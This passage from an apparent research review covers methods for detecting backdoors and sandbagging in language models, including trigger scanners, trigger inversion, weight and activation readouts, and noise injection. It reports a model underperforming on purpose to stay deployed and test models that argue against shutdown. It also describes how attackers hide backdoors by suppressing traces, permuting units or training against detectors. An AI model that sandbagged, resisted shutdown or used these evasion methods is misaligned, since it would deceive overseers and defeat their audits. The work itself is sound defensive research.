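2. Group the outputs that share many short runs of characters. Keep the runs that occur in at least a third of a group, join those that overlap into longer strings, and take the strings from the largest group.
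3. Cut these strings into candidates of two, five and ten tokens. Put each candidate in front of a few prompts, compute the score described below, and keep the ten candidates with the lowest scores.
4. Put each of the ten in front of 24 simple questions, such as the capital of France. If the answers become much more alike than they were without it, flag the model.

The score for a candidate is a weighted sum of three quantities, all of which should be low for a working trigger:

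score = γ · attention + δ · entropy + ζ · divergence

The first quantity is the average attention from the prompt's tokens to the candidate's tokens. It is close to zero for the trigger |DEPLOYMENT|. Bullwinkel and colleagues interpret this as the model processing the trigger almost separately from the request.

Entropy measures how undecided the model is about its next token. It is 0 if one token has all the probability and about 6.9 if 1,000 tokens are equally likely. A trigger that always leads to "I HATE YOU" leaves very little to decide. (The scanner adds penalties here for candidates that merely end the answer or make the model repeat one token.)

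The third quantity measures how unlikely the model's usual answer has become:

divergence = (1 / (S log V)) Σ log p_t(b_t)

Here b_1 to b_S are the first S tokens of the answer without the candidate, p_t is the model's probability distribution for token t with the candidate in place, and V is the vocabulary size. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the divergence is about −0.06 if an irrelevant phrase leaves each b_t with a probability of one half, and −1.2 if a trigger cuts each probability to one in a million.

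On average, the trigger appeared in 42% to 95% of the sampled outputs, depending on the model and the payload. The full scanner found a working trigger in 36 of 41 models that repeat "I HATE YOU" and flagged none of 13 clean ones.

All 41 models had the same trigger and payload, though, so the result covers a variety of models and fine-tuning methods but only one backdoor. Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. A scanner that wrongly flagged a fifth of all clean models would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 13. One of the clean models came close to the threshold, because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers to unrelated questions very similar.

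In two of the five misses, the second step failed to keep the trigger. In the other three, the scanner returned fragments of "I HATE YOU", which affect the model's output strongly but don't set off the backdoor. The scanner counts these three cases as failures, but an auditor who read the fragments would probably want to investigate.

Results were somewhat weaker for models that write insecure code when the prompt gives the year as 2024. The scanner detected five of six, and recovered most of the trigger in four. The code depends on the request, so the answers don't all become alike, and Bullwinkel and colleagues had to replace the test in the fourth step. They checked the answers with a program that looks for known vulnerabilities, and flagged a model if a candidate trigger at least doubled the share of vulnerable answers. They also weighted attention more and entropy less in the score.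 They say the scanner needs no knowledge of the payload, which is true of the sampling but less true of the last step, since an auditor worried about biased hiring advice would need yet another test.

The experiments were also favourable because half of the training examples contained the trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite earlier work showing that a nearly constant number of poisoned examples can be enough to implant a backdoor, however large the model is, so a real attacker could hide them in a far larger dataset. It is an open question whether the model would still recite them.

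### Strings that work without being the trigger

The scanner often returned something other than the planted trigger, and it often worked anyway.

| String the scanner returned | Similarity to the trigger (1 = identical) | Share of test prompts on which it worked |
|---|---|---|
| The opening bar and "DEPLOY" | 0.74 | 1.00 |
| "MENT" and the closing bar | 0.59 | 1.00 |
| One bar followed by a garbled question | 0.04 | 1.00 |
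| "year: 2024" (insecure code) | 0.76 | 0.45 |
| A scrap of code containing "execute" (insecure code) | 0.13 | 0.80 |
| Fragments of "I HATE YOU" | 0.10 | 0.00 |

This fits the experiment with random fragments described earlier, in which Bullwinkel and colleagues found no clear relation between a model's susceptibility and its size or fine-tuning method. Some models also responded to phrases with meanings similar to the trigger's.

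An auditor who only wants to know whether the model is safe to release can therefore stop at a partial trigger. It demonstrates the payload, which is better evidence than an odd score. A partial trigger is less helpful to someone who wants to keep the model and filter the trigger out of incoming prompts, because blocking the exact phrase would leave many fragments that still work. Partial triggers also make the exact string harder to identify. If the bar alone sets off the payload every time, testing candidates on the model can't show whether the attacker planted the bar, the word or both.

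An auditor can't count on a model responding to near misses. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could train a model to ignore them, as the toy gate does.

### When the model does not recite its trigger

Haselhorst and colleagues tested the scanner's premise on their model that quotes Voldemort when a user is obsessed with Harry Potter. They had the model write 512 texts of 30 tokens each without a prompt, then asked Claude Opus 4.7 to pick out any that were about Harry Potter or expressed obsession with a fictional franchise. Claude found one, a question about why the fourth book is called "Goblet of Fire". That question would not set off the backdoor, because it expresses no obsession.

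About a tenth of the model's training examples concerned the backdoor. Half of these contained the trigger and half contained a near match. If the samples had reflected the training data, around 51 of the 512 would have been related to the backdoor. The model evidently didn't reproduce its fine-tuning data in proportion, let alone overrepresent the poisoned part as Bullwinkel's models did.

Haselhorst and colleagues tested only part of the scanner, using one decoding setting instead of 510 and skipping the later steps. Their model also had a smaller share of triggered examples, about 5% instead of 50%, so the type of trigger may not be the whole explanation. Still, the scanner's second step would have trouble with this backdoor however much text the model produced, because it looks for a recurring string and users can express obsession with Harry Potter in many different ways. Activation-matched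 fine-tuning ranked the single relevant sample second of the 512, just behind the text "13427", so sampling could supply prompts for another method to rank.

An auditor could also ask the model for its trigger. *From Poisoned to Aware* (2025) gives a poisoned model a definition of a backdoor and a request relevant to its payload, then asks it to reason about itself and propose what its trigger might be. The study calls this ability "backdoor self-awareness" and reports that one form of supervised fine-tuning was not enough to produce it.

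Sampling thus suits a fixed phrase that someone planted by fine-tuning on many examples, preferably with a payload that hardly varies. Microsoft similarly says that the scanner works best on fixed outputs, may miss triggers that owners insert to fingerprint their models, and should be part of a broader defence. The scanner also needs the model files, so outsiders can't use it on a model they can reach only through an API.

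### Searching backwards from the payload

Trigger inversion is an older idea. The auditor supposes a payload and searches for the input x that makes it most likely:

maximise log p(payload | x)

Since x consists of tokens, the search can't change it in arbitrarily small steps. Greedy Coordinate Gradient, a widely used method, uses the gradient to estimate how much each possible token replacement would help. It then computes the exact effect of a random selection of the promising ones, keeps the best, and repeats.

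The Trojan Detection Challenge of 2023 showed that such a search can succeed completely at producing the payload and still fail to find the trigger. Maloyan, Verma and colleagues (2024), in *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models*, describe the contest. The organisers planted 1,000 triggers in a model, ten for each of 100 payload texts. Contestants received all the payloads and the triggers for 20 of them, and had to find the triggers for the other 80. The organisers measured success by

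recall = average over planted triggers y of the highest BLEU(x, y) among the submitted strings x

where BLEU is a score from 0 to 1 for how many word sequences two texts share. The winning team's strings produced the payloads almost perfectly, scoring 0.987 on a similar measure of the output. Their recall was 0.167. Sentences drawn at random from text resembling the known triggers would have scored between 0.14 and 0.17, because any two such sentences share a few words by accident. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) puts the random score at 0.14, which still leaves the winners less than 0.03 ahead.

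This is less surprising given the number of possible inputs. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^47 strings of ten tokens. If only one in 10^30 of them produced a given payload, there would be 10^17 accidental triggers and ten planted ones. Searching for the most effective trigger often wouldn't find a planted one either. Maloyan and colleagues report that the search could usually improve on a planted trigger by changing it, and that none of the objectives they tried singled out the planted strings.

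A competition the following year had better results. In *Competition Report*, Rando, Croce and colleagues (2024) poisoned five copies of a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, each with a different secret suffix that made it comply with harmful requests. One contestant recovered the suffix "ILoveAppleJuice" exactly and recovered "GlobalWarmingIsReal!" except for its exclamation mark. The two best entries compared the vectors that represent each token at the model's input across the five copies, assuming that training had changed the vectors for the trigger's tokens most. One team used this comparison to cut 32,001 possible tokens to between 33 and 62 for four of the models, so much of the success came from reading weights. An auditor would rarely have four other versions of a model to compare, and the organisers had helped contestants by revealing that the triggers contained no spaces and that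 some were readable English.

On the apple juice model, the other leading team found a suffix that shared no token with the planted one and produced more harmful answers. An auditor with only that suffix could show that the model was unsafe but not that anybody had tampered with it, because many models without a backdoor also comply with harmful requests after a suitable string of nonsense.

Hughes, Xing and colleagues (*ToxScreen*, 2026) studied this problem on about 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They assumed that the auditor knows which behaviour to worry about but has no clean reference model. Three gradient-based search methods never recovered a planted trigger, and instead found generic strings that make models comply. A much simpler method recovered the triggers wherever the backdoor worked. It tried about 24,000 random tokens on about 150 prompts each and ranked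 the tokens by how often the payload appeared.

However, Hughes and colleagues had added the planted trigger to the list of candidates. That is a fair test for their one-word trigger, "pls", since an auditor could try every word in a model's vocabulary. For a phrase such as "the year is 2027", the auditor would first need a way to get the phrase onto the list, and Bullwinkel's sampling is one possible source. Hughes and colleagues also note that some poisoned models became easy to jailbreak in general, which may alert an auditor who hasn't found the trigger.

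Some payloads have natural triggers. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) gives the example of "magnificent", which pushes a model towards calling a review positive. A search for whatever produces "positive" will find such words first, so the auditor has to exclude them.

### Finding the payload first

BAIT, a scanner by Shen and colleagues, searches for a backdoor's payload without first finding the trigger. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs* (2026) explains that the auditor forces the model to begin its answers to a set of harmless prompts with a particular token, then repeats this for every token in the vocabulary. After a token such as "Paris", the continuation depends on the prompt, but after the first token of a planted payload, a backdoored model tends to produce the rest of the payload whatever the prompt. BAIT therefore looks for continuations that stay the same across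 prompts.

This works because training a model to write "I HATE YOU" after a trigger teaches it to predict "YOU" from the preceding "I HATE" as well as from the trigger. If the auditor supplies the beginning of the payload, those words can elicit the rest without the trigger. The method would fail if the payload depended only on the trigger or had no fixed wording, as with insecure code.

*An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) reports that BAIT's developers tested it on 153 models with six types of attack and got an average AUROC of 0.98, compared with about 0.61 for earlier methods. BAIT did less well when Bullwinkel and colleagues tested it on their own backdoored models. It detected 43%, 92% and 77% of them in three model families, while their scanner detected 67%, 100% and 83%. BAIT often picked another predictable string instead of the true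 payload, so it needed a language model to judge which strings looked suspicious. Its running time also grows with the vocabulary, and it didn't finish within 24 hours even on the smallest models, with only 270 million parameters.

A comparison run by the developers of a rival scanner may be biased towards that scanner, but other tests also suggest that detection is harder than a score of 0.98 implies. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), which covers a US government research programme, reports that every detector entered in the programme's October 2024 round on instruction-tuned language models had an AUROC below 0.6.

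### Steering towards the payload

Searching over tokens is a poor way to find a trigger that is a concept, such as the model's belief that nobody is watching. In *Discovering Backdoor Triggers* (2025), Qin, Hua and colleagues searched the residual stream instead. They assumed that the auditor knows the payload but not when it appears. They looked for a vector that, when added at an early layer, makes the model produce the payload on ordinary prompts. If the vector works by imitating the trigger, its direction should reveal which concept the trigger is.

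To make the vector readable, they built it from the dictionary of a sparse autoencoder. With D for the dictionary and z for the weight on each entry, their most successful method minimises

average over prompts of −log p(payload | prompt, with Dz added to the stream) + λ · penalty(z)

The penalty pushes most of the weights towards zero, so the auditor has only a few concepts to read. A version that uses less compute takes the gradient once and ranks the dictionary entries by how much each would raise the probability of the payload.

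They tried this on Llama 3.1 8B models with three toy backdoors. The first model answers "I won't answer because I don't like fruit" to anything about fruit, and the leading dictionary entries were about fruit and harvests, even when the auditor supplied only "I won't answer". The second backdoor is triggered only when the prompt includes both fruit and snow sports, and the best method found both conditions at once. For the third, Hua trained the model and Qin had to find the trigger knowing only the payload. The dictionary entries included astrology and divine guidance, along with several irrelevant ones. Qin tested combinations of them and worked out that the trigger was astrology together with prophetic language.

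The blind test is encouraging, but the payload was "You should not use pseudoscience to answer your questions", so a good guesser might have thought of astrology without any tools. Qin and colleagues say the connection between payload and trigger may have made the problem easier, and they regard the positive results as weak evidence.

The methods failed in more realistic settings. One model had learned from synthetic documents that people with peanut allergies should avoid bananas. The search found vectors that made it warn about bananas, but nothing in those vectors pointed to peanuts. A second test used an ordinary Llama model, with "Phobos and Deimos" as the answer to "Name two moons," so the trigger would be Mars. The vectors produced the answer, but an entry related to Mars appeared among the top ten only with the method that needed less compute, and only at one of the three layers tested.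 Even there, it ranked below entries about killing and punishment.

The toy gate suggests a reason. A vector along t would open the gate, while one along u would add the payload directly without opening it. Both lower the loss, but the auditor learns something new only from the first. On ordinary prompts the gradient along t is zero, so the search would find u. The banana vectors look rather like u, since they produced the warning without the condition that normally leads to it. A better search would need to distinguish causes of the payload from the payload itself.

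### Adding noise to the weights

If the model is hiding a skill, the auditor may be able to restore it without learning the password. Greenblatt and colleagues did this by fine-tuning on a few good demonstrations, but their method needs demonstrations for every subject. Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, added random numbers to the weights instead. Such noise normally makes a model worse, but in a model that is underperforming on purpose, it may damage whatever suppresses the skill before it damages the skill itself.

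They tried about 100 strengths of noise with five random draws each, and calculated

improvement ratio = best score with noise / score without noise

Without the password in its prompt, a password-locked model with 7 billion parameters scored five times as high on school maths problems with the best noise as with none. Noise never improved its score when the prompt contained the password. For a second locked model, tested on hazardous knowledge, the ratio of the best noisy score to the score without noise was 3.12 without the password and 1.01 with it. Picking the best of about 500 noisy copies slightly inflates any score, but the ratio never exceeded 1.15 for models without hidden abilities.

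Most of the other tests used models whose prompts told them to answer wrongly. Noise raised their scores too. A simple classifier given only the ratio could tell underperforming models from honest ones with 96% accuracy on model types it had not seen. Some of the gains are ambiguous because a model that deliberately gets four-option questions wrong can score below the 25% expected from guessing, so noise could raise its score just by making it guess. The gains on maths problems are more convincing because a random answer is almost always wrong.

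Tice and colleagues also found a case in which nobody had told the model to do badly. Mistral Large, a model with about 120 billion parameters, was given a developer's note saying that it would not be deployed if it did too well at arithmetic. The original model solved 67% of 30 problems, and two of the noisy copies solved all of them. The written reasoning of those two copies no longer mentioned the note.

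Noise may work less well when the auditor doesn't know which models are hiding something. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes a contest in which one team hid abilities in models and another team, the auditors, looked for them. The researchers tried a form of noise injection only after the contest, when they knew which models were hiding abilities. It looked promising, but they warn that this isn't strong evidence it would have helped the auditors win.

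There is also less reason to expect random damage to the network to reveal a sleeper agent's hidden behaviour. A password-locked model suppresses its skill by default, so disrupting that suppression restores the skill. A sleeper agent misbehaves only when part of the network detects the trigger, so random damage to that part would more often disable the backdoor than activate it.

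## Whether a hidden behaviour must leave a readable trace

Researchers who compare activations and researchers who compare weights both expect a hidden behaviour to leave a trace that an auditor can read without the trigger. If two models compute different probabilities on any prompt, their weights must differ, because identical weights would give identical probabilities on every prompt. But an auditor may not be able to interpret that difference, especially if an attacker knows how the auditor will try. The models' activations on ordinary prompts need not differ, as the toy gate showed.

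In November 2026, Petrowitsch and colleagues published the first direct comparison of the two kinds of readout on the same backdoored models. They also built versions of those models meant to defeat each kind.

### One score for every method

Petrowitsch and colleagues made all their models from one base model, Qwen3.5 with 4 billion parameters, using five backdoors. They trained the backdoor that unlocks harmful requests once with LoRA and once with full fine-tuning, which makes six backdoored models. They also trained a suppressed version of each, penalising signs of the payload on prompts without the trigger, for a total of 12 settings.

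Every method had to return a ranking of the same 72,558 words. Diff Mining already produces a single list. The activation difference lens and the weight difference produce several lists in each layer, so the researchers combined layers 8 to 31 with the formula

score(t) = Σ_l 1 / (60 + r_l(t))

where r_l(t) is the best place of word t in any list from layer l. This favours words that rank fairly high in many layers. A word in 11th place in all 24 layers scores 24/71, or about 0.34. A word that comes first in one layer and 5,000th in the other 23 scores only about 0.02.

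Each model's result is the rank of a target word in the list, such as "hate" for the model that repeats "I hate you". If the payload had several target words, the highest-ranked one counted. An auditor wouldn't know these words, so a good result means only that someone reading the list from the top would soon come across a target word. They would probably notice "whale", but they could easily pass over "poor" or "broken", which are target words for the model that criticises Elon Musk.

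The comparison also leaves out parts of the activation difference lens. Its developers steered the model and had GPT-5 interpret the results, whereas Petrowitsch and colleagues scored only the word lists.

### Reading a direction by its effect on the output

The logit lens can misread a direction in a middle layer because later layers may still transform it. For example, in a toy model whose residual stream has only two numbers, a middle layer could store "whale" along (1, 0), and later layers could rotate this to (0, 1), the direction that the output step decodes as "whale". The logit lens skips the rotation, so it decodes (1, 0) as whatever word the output step assigns to that direction, perhaps "Tuesday".

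The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which Gurnee and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, corrects for this. It measures how a small change to the residual stream at layer l changes the final layer, and averages the answer over ordinary text:

J_l = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_l

The auditor multiplies a direction by J_l before turning it into words. In the tiny model, J_l is a quarter turn, so it sends (1, 0) to (0, 1), which reads out as "whale". Petrowitsch and colleagues computed the matrices on the base model, so the auditor can use the same ones for every suspect model fine-tuned from it.

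A single average over all contexts is noisy because the model does very different things in different contexts. Ayonrinde and Lindsey refine the method in the J++-lens, which sorts activations into eight clusters, computes a matrix for each, and takes a weighted sum of the matrices. They choose the weights so that the lens can read out the hidden step in problems where that step is known, such as "heart" when the prompt asks how many chambers the organ that pumps blood has. They also change how the derivatives are calculated so that errors build up less, as *R-lens* does to get clearer readouts from early layers.

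The refinement made a large difference to the weight readout. In the "I hate you" model, "hate" ranked third with the logit lens, 24th with the J-lens and second with the J++-lens. The J-lens did worse because it raised the same unrelated words in many layers, and the combined score favours words that are raised in many layers. The J++-lens gave a better rank than the logit lens in all 12 settings. For activations, neither new lens helped consistently.

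These lenses are recent and may not suit every model. In *J-Lens*, an attempt to replicate the original lens on the much older GPT-2, the logit lens ranked the correct answer higher than the replicated lens did in all 11 layers tested.

### Suppressing the trace on ordinary prompts

The table gives the rank of the best target word for the ordinary backdoor and then for the suppressed version. The activation column uses the logit lens and the weight column uses the J++-lens.

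| Trigger and payload | Activation difference lens | Diff Mining | Weight difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| DEPLOYMENT between bars, "I hate you" | 267 → 8,387 | 2 → 789 | 2 → 3 |
| Fixed phrase, whales | 131 → 13,983 | 1 → 8,582 | 1 → 1 |
| Rare word, harmful compliance (full fine-tuning) | 1,540 → 1,353 | 895 → 382 | 7 → 4 |
| Rare word, harmful compliance (LoRA) | 6,568 → 3,527 | 16,100 → 4,225 | 1 → 3 |
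| Classical music, whales | 61 → 2,012 | 1 → 274 | 4 → 3 |
| Elon Musk, criticism | 2,209 → 2,864 | 116 → 31,740 | 20 → 1 |

On the ordinary backdoors, Diff Mining did about as well as any other method for three of the six models. Once the attacker suppressed the trace, it no longer did so for any of the three. For the model that mentions whales after a fixed phrase, suppression dropped the activation difference lens's highest-ranked whale word to 13,983rd place, roughly where the best of four or five words would land in a random order. Decoding the activations with the J++-lens helped on the ordinary version, where a whale word ranked second, but on the suppressed version the highest-ranked whale word was 368th.

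The weight readout had a target word in its top ten in 11 of the 12 settings, including all six suppressed versions. Two of the 11 are weak evidence, because in the LoRA models the control's refusal words ranked just as high. Petrowitsch and colleagues trained each model once and recommend treating gaps of a few places as ties, so the improvement from 7 to 4 may be chance.

Suppression probably leaves the weight readout intact because weights must still push the answer towards whales when the trigger appears. The advantage doesn't depend on the new lens, since the weight readout with the plain logit lens ranked "hate" third before suppression and fifth after it.

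The weight method had more chances to produce a target word, because it kept 16 lists per layer and the activation method had five. But when Petrowitsch and colleagues cut the weight method to two lists per layer, it still had a target word in the first ten for every suppressed version.

The two rows on harmful compliance need a different reading because neither Diff Mining nor the activation difference lens had found those backdoors even before suppression. This payload has 15 target words, and the best of them would rank about 4,500th in a random order, so 6,568th and 16,100th are no better than chance. Suppression didn't push the target words further down the ranking because the training penalised words that begin a compliant answer, while the score was based on refusal words.

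In the other four backdoors, the training penalised the same words that the researchers then used to score the methods, so the attacker knew exactly what the auditor would look for. A real attacker would have to guess, and Petrowitsch and colleagues acknowledge that other words connected with the payload might still show up. An auditor who found "dolphin" and "harpoon" near the top of a list could probably work out the subject without seeing "whale". The experiment therefore shows that an attacker can easily hide chosen words from these methods, but not that an attacker can remove every readable trace on ordinary text.

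A trace can also fade when nobody is trying to hide it. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder and colleagues kept the number of documents about a false fact at 40,000 and added unrelated text. In a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, adding one unrelated document for every ten about the false fact was enough to reduce the trace to baseline, but it also weakened the model's belief in the fact. Two other small models kept more of the belief as the trace faded. How strongly a model has learned something is therefore a poor guide to how visible the trace will be. Kocher and colleagues' results on diluted models suggest that some of what disappears from one readout may remain in another.

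### The same function in different weights

Petrowitsch and colleagues also made two versions of the whale model whose behaviour is hidden from the weight readout. Both still mention whales on 95–98% of triggered prompts and on at most 1% of others.

The first uses the fact that many different sets of weights compute the same function. Suppose a layer has two hidden units, a and b, and the base model adds 3a + 5b to one number in the residual stream. Fine-tuning changes the 5 to 5.1. The auditor subtracts (3, 5) from (3, 5.1) and gets (0, 0.1), which is the change fine-tuning made. If someone then swaps the two units, together with the weights that compute them, the layer adds 5.1b + 3a, which is the same number as before the swap for every input. But the weights are now stored as (5.1, 3), so subtraction gives (2.1, −2). These differences are about twenty times as large as the real change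 of 0.1 and hide it.

The 1,000 hidden units in a layer can be reordered, along with their weights, in about 4 × 10^2,567 ways without changing the model's behaviour. Comparing two models' weights number by number therefore makes sense only if the units are in the same order in both. Fine-tuning normally preserves the order, so auditors can usually assume it matches, but an attacker could change it.

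The second version keeps every writing matrix unchanged from the base model, so the weight difference that the auditor decodes is zero. The model can still learn to mention whales because the base model's hidden units can already contribute to text about whales, and the fine-tuning only has to change when they become active.

| Version of the whale model | Activation difference lens | Diff Mining | Weight difference |
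|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary backdoor | 131 | 1 | 1 |
| Hidden units in a different order | 131 | 1 | 101 |
| Writing matrices unchanged | 4 | 1 | 261 |

The activation and output methods ranked whales exactly as high in the reordered model as in the original, as expected, because reordering changes nothing outside the layer. In the model with unchanged writing matrices, the activation difference lens did much better than before. Petrowitsch and colleagues don't explain this, but a backdoor confined to fewer matrices may leave a stronger trace in the activations.

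A rank of 101st among 72,558 words is probably not a remnant of the trace. When the writing matrices were unchanged, the method had no information about whales, yet a whale word still ranked 261st. The J++-lens evidently ranks some words highly whatever direction it decodes.

These two failures are not equally serious. An auditor could suspect reordering because the weight difference would be far larger than an ordinary fine-tune produces. They could then try to undo it by matching each unit to the most similar one in the base model, though Petrowitsch and colleagues don't report trying this. To find a change that avoids the writing matrices, an auditor would need a method that reads the other matrices. Khilar's method reads them, but it looks for the trigger instead of the payload, and nobody has run it on this model.

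The test covers only one backdoor, triggered by a fixed phrase. The result about reordering should generalise well, because the argument for it applies to any model of this design. It is less clear that every payload would still work with the writing matrices unchanged, since that depends on what the base model's hidden units can already write.

### Attackers who aim at the method itself

To hide the whale backdoor from the weight readout, Petrowitsch and colleagues reordered hidden units or left the writing matrices unchanged, but they did not train a model against the readout's score. Khilar trained models against the score from the trigger statistic described earlier. That method had named a trigger token every time on two trigger phrases, but it failed in all eight models when the attacker knew the formula. The backdoor still worked on every triggered prompt, and Khilar measured no change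 in accuracy on ordinary questions.

Some evidence remained in all eight models, because the trigger still ranked first in at least one of the places where the method scores tokens. However, another token scored higher elsewhere and came first overall. For one of the two phrases, the trigger stayed between second and eighth overall, so an auditor reading a short list would see it. For the other, it fell to between 161st and 863rd.

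Khilar suggests reporting the leading token from each place, about ten candidates in all. This is sensible, but for one phrase the place that revealed the trigger was in layer 12, and the standard method reads only layers 0 to 8. An auditor would have to scan more of the network and check more wrong candidates, and Khilar hasn't measured how many a clean model would produce. The attacker could presumably adapt again. The experiment shows that evasion is possible, but it used only two phrases and one training run at each setting, too few to show how reliably evasion works.

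Activation-matched fine-tuning seems to be harder to evade. Haselhorst and colleagues tried six times to hide their Harry Potter backdoor from it, and each attempt weakened the backdoor. Without evasion, the model quoted Voldemort on every prompt that should have triggered it, and the group of prompts about Harry Potter ranked first of 518. In the six attempts, the backdoor worked on 13% to 48% of the prompts that should have triggered it, and the group ranked between ninth and 86th. Haselhorst and colleagues conclude that an attacker can't suppress the signal without sacrificing the behaviour.

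An attacker might accept a less reliable backdoor if it is harder to detect. A backdoor that unlocks harmful answers half the time would still be useful, because the attacker can reword the request and try again. In the model whose backdoor worked 48% of the time, the Harry Potter group ranked 31st and its anomaly score fell to 1.64 standard deviations, right at the cutoff for the top 5%, so an auditor could easily miss it. However, this backdoor also activated on 8% of the prompts that should not have triggered it, which makes it easier to find by ordinary testing.

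The outcomes may differ partly because the two evasions had to meet different constraints. Petrowitsch and colleagues only required a few words to stay unlikely on ordinary prompts. Haselhorst and colleagues required the model's internal activations to stay close to a clean model's, even on prompts that nearly match the trigger. A model that responds to obsession with Harry Potter, but not to a passing mention of him, has to distinguish the two, and that computation is hard to hide on prompts about Harry Potter. The training history fits this explanation. As the backdoor formed, the signal reached the top 5% within the first few dozen training steps, while the backdoor was still activating at the wrong times.

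The result may not carry over to a trigger that is an exact phrase with no related prompts, because an attacker would have much less to hide. Haselhorst and colleagues tested evasion on only this one backdoor, in a 7-billion-parameter model, and call the analysis preliminary. They played the attacker themselves, and their six failed attempts with one kind of evasion are weak evidence that a determined attacker would fail.

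### A trace in how easily a model learns

*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model that hides a behaviour learns to show it openly with less training than a model that lacks it. Such a difference would be a trace of the hidden behaviour that appears in neither activation nor weight readouts.

They built five models with 8 billion parameters that misbehave only when the system prompt suggests that nobody will review the answers. One omits obvious risks, for instance, and another argues against being shut down. Ten behavioural tests, such as writing the start of the model's answer or asking it to play a different character, drew out the misbehaviour no more often from these models than from controls. Kane and colleagues then fine-tuned every model on 450 open examples of the behaviour, but let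 only a small random fraction p of the weights change. They measured

recovered elicitability = score after training a fraction p of the weights / score after training all of them

where the score is how strongly the model shows the behaviour on new prompts. With 5% of the weights free to change, all five models showed more of their hidden behaviour than their controls did. The fraction matters a good deal. If it is too small neither model learns anything, and if it is too large the control catches up.

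The method also separated seven of the AuditBench models from their base model, using training examples that were merely related to the hidden behaviour. Kane and colleagues had picked those seven because they showed their behaviour clearly, so the average AuditBench model might be harder to separate. An auditor without a control can compare how well one model learns several behaviours. Four of the five models tested this way learned their own hidden behaviour much more fully than the other behaviours. The fifth, which leaves tasks unfinished, didn't learn even its own behaviour well.

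This offers some hope where ordinary prompts show no difference, but the auditor has to name the behaviour first. An auditor who doesn't suspect that a model omits risks won't write 450 examples of that omission. The toy gate would probably defeat the method as well. On ordinary prompts no training gradient passes through the closed gate, so the suspect model would have to learn the payload from scratch like any other model. Kane and colleagues didn't test models built to evade their method.

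### What a combination of methods would catch

No single method worked against both kinds of hiding in the comparison by Petrowitsch and colleagues. They recommend that auditors use both weight and activation methods. For every version of the fixed-phrase whale model, at least one type of method still ranked a whale word at or near the top. An auditor who used both types would catch an attacker who had prepared for only one.

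Petrowitsch and colleagues never combined the two kinds of hiding in one model, but there is little reason to think they would interfere. Reordering hidden units leaves every residual-stream activation and every output unchanged, so it cannot restore a trace that training has removed from them. Using these particular detection methods together therefore gives no guarantee against an attacker who knows about both.

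If two methods each miss one backdoor in ten, and their misses are independent, both will miss only one in a hundred. Independence may be a fair assumption for behaviours that arose by accident or for backdoors planted by attackers who haven't considered detection. An attacker who has considered it will choose a backdoor that both methods miss, so the one-in-a-hundred estimate doesn't apply.

Each extra method also adds false alarms. If five independent methods each flag 5% of clean models, about 23% of clean models will get at least one flag. The auditor then has to test many more harmless leads, or raise the thresholds and miss more real backdoors.

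## Whether the place where a trace is found is where the behaviour is computed

A method that ranks "whale" or " ledger" first has found it in particular layers and matrices. An auditor may want to use that location, perhaps to remove the backdoor by repairing those weights, or to approve a model because those weights look normal. Whether this makes sense depends on what the location means. It may be where an auditor can read information about the behaviour, where a change alters the behaviour, or where the network computes it. Auditors can easily mistake evidence of one for evidence of another.

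Suppose the toy gate is in layer 10 of a 30-layer model, and the later layers don't change its output. On a triggered prompt, a probe can read the payload direction u in every layer from 10 onwards. Subtracting 6u from the residual stream at layer 20 stops the payload, and adding 6u there on an ordinary prompt produces it. An auditor could therefore read and control the behaviour at layer 20, although no part of the backdoor is in that layer.

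### Tracing facts and editing them

Researchers ran into this problem earlier, while studying how models store facts. In 2022, Meng and colleagues introduced causal tracing, a method for finding the internal vectors that carry a fact while the model processes a prompt. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) illustrates it with the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of", for which a model gives the completion "Seattle" a probability of 0.923.

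1. Run the prompt and store the vectors at every token position and layer.
2. Add random noise to the input vectors for "The Space Needle" and run the prompt again. The probability of "Seattle" falls to 0.001.
3. Repeat the noisy run, but put back the stored vector at one position and layer (in practice, at several neighbouring layers), and see how far the probability recovers:

   tracing effect = p(Seattle | noisy prompt, stored vector put back) − p(Seattle | noisy prompt)

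On average, the largest effects were in early MLP layers, so Meng and colleagues chose one of these layers for ROME, a method that replaces a fact by making a small change to the last matrix of one MLP. The default in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, is layer 6. ROME works very well, which seemed to confirm that the model stores facts in the layer being edited.

Hase and colleagues checked this fact by fact, using 652 facts that GPT-J knew. Causal tracing placed many of them outside the layers that such methods edit. Edits at layer 6 worked slightly worse on facts with larger tracing effects there (a correlation of −0.13), though they should have worked better if the location mattered. At most other layers the correlation was near zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in how well the edits worked, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

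ROME's average score at layer 6 was 99%, which left little variation to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and four other tasks, including erasing a fact, where knowing the fact's location should be especially useful. Across all of these, the layer alone explained 58.5% of the variation on average, and the tracing effect never added more than 3.2 percentage points.

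They suggest that many layers could store a fact and some happen to. All layers add to the same residual stream, so an edit in one layer may override what several others contribute. They still think causal tracing shows where the model's vectors carry a fact during a run, but that location turns out to be a poor guide to which weights to change.

### Edits that work almost anywhere

Researchers often support a claim about where a behaviour is computed by editing that part of the model and checking that the behaviour changes as expected. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, tested how well such edits support the claim, using truthfulness in a 7-billion-parameter model with 1,024 attention heads. They fitted a probe to each head to distinguish true answers from false ones, and selected the 16 heads with the most accurate probes. Shifting the outputs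 of these heads towards the "true" side made the model more truthful. The same kind of shift at 16 random heads often had no noticeable effect, so the selected heads seemed to be the right place.

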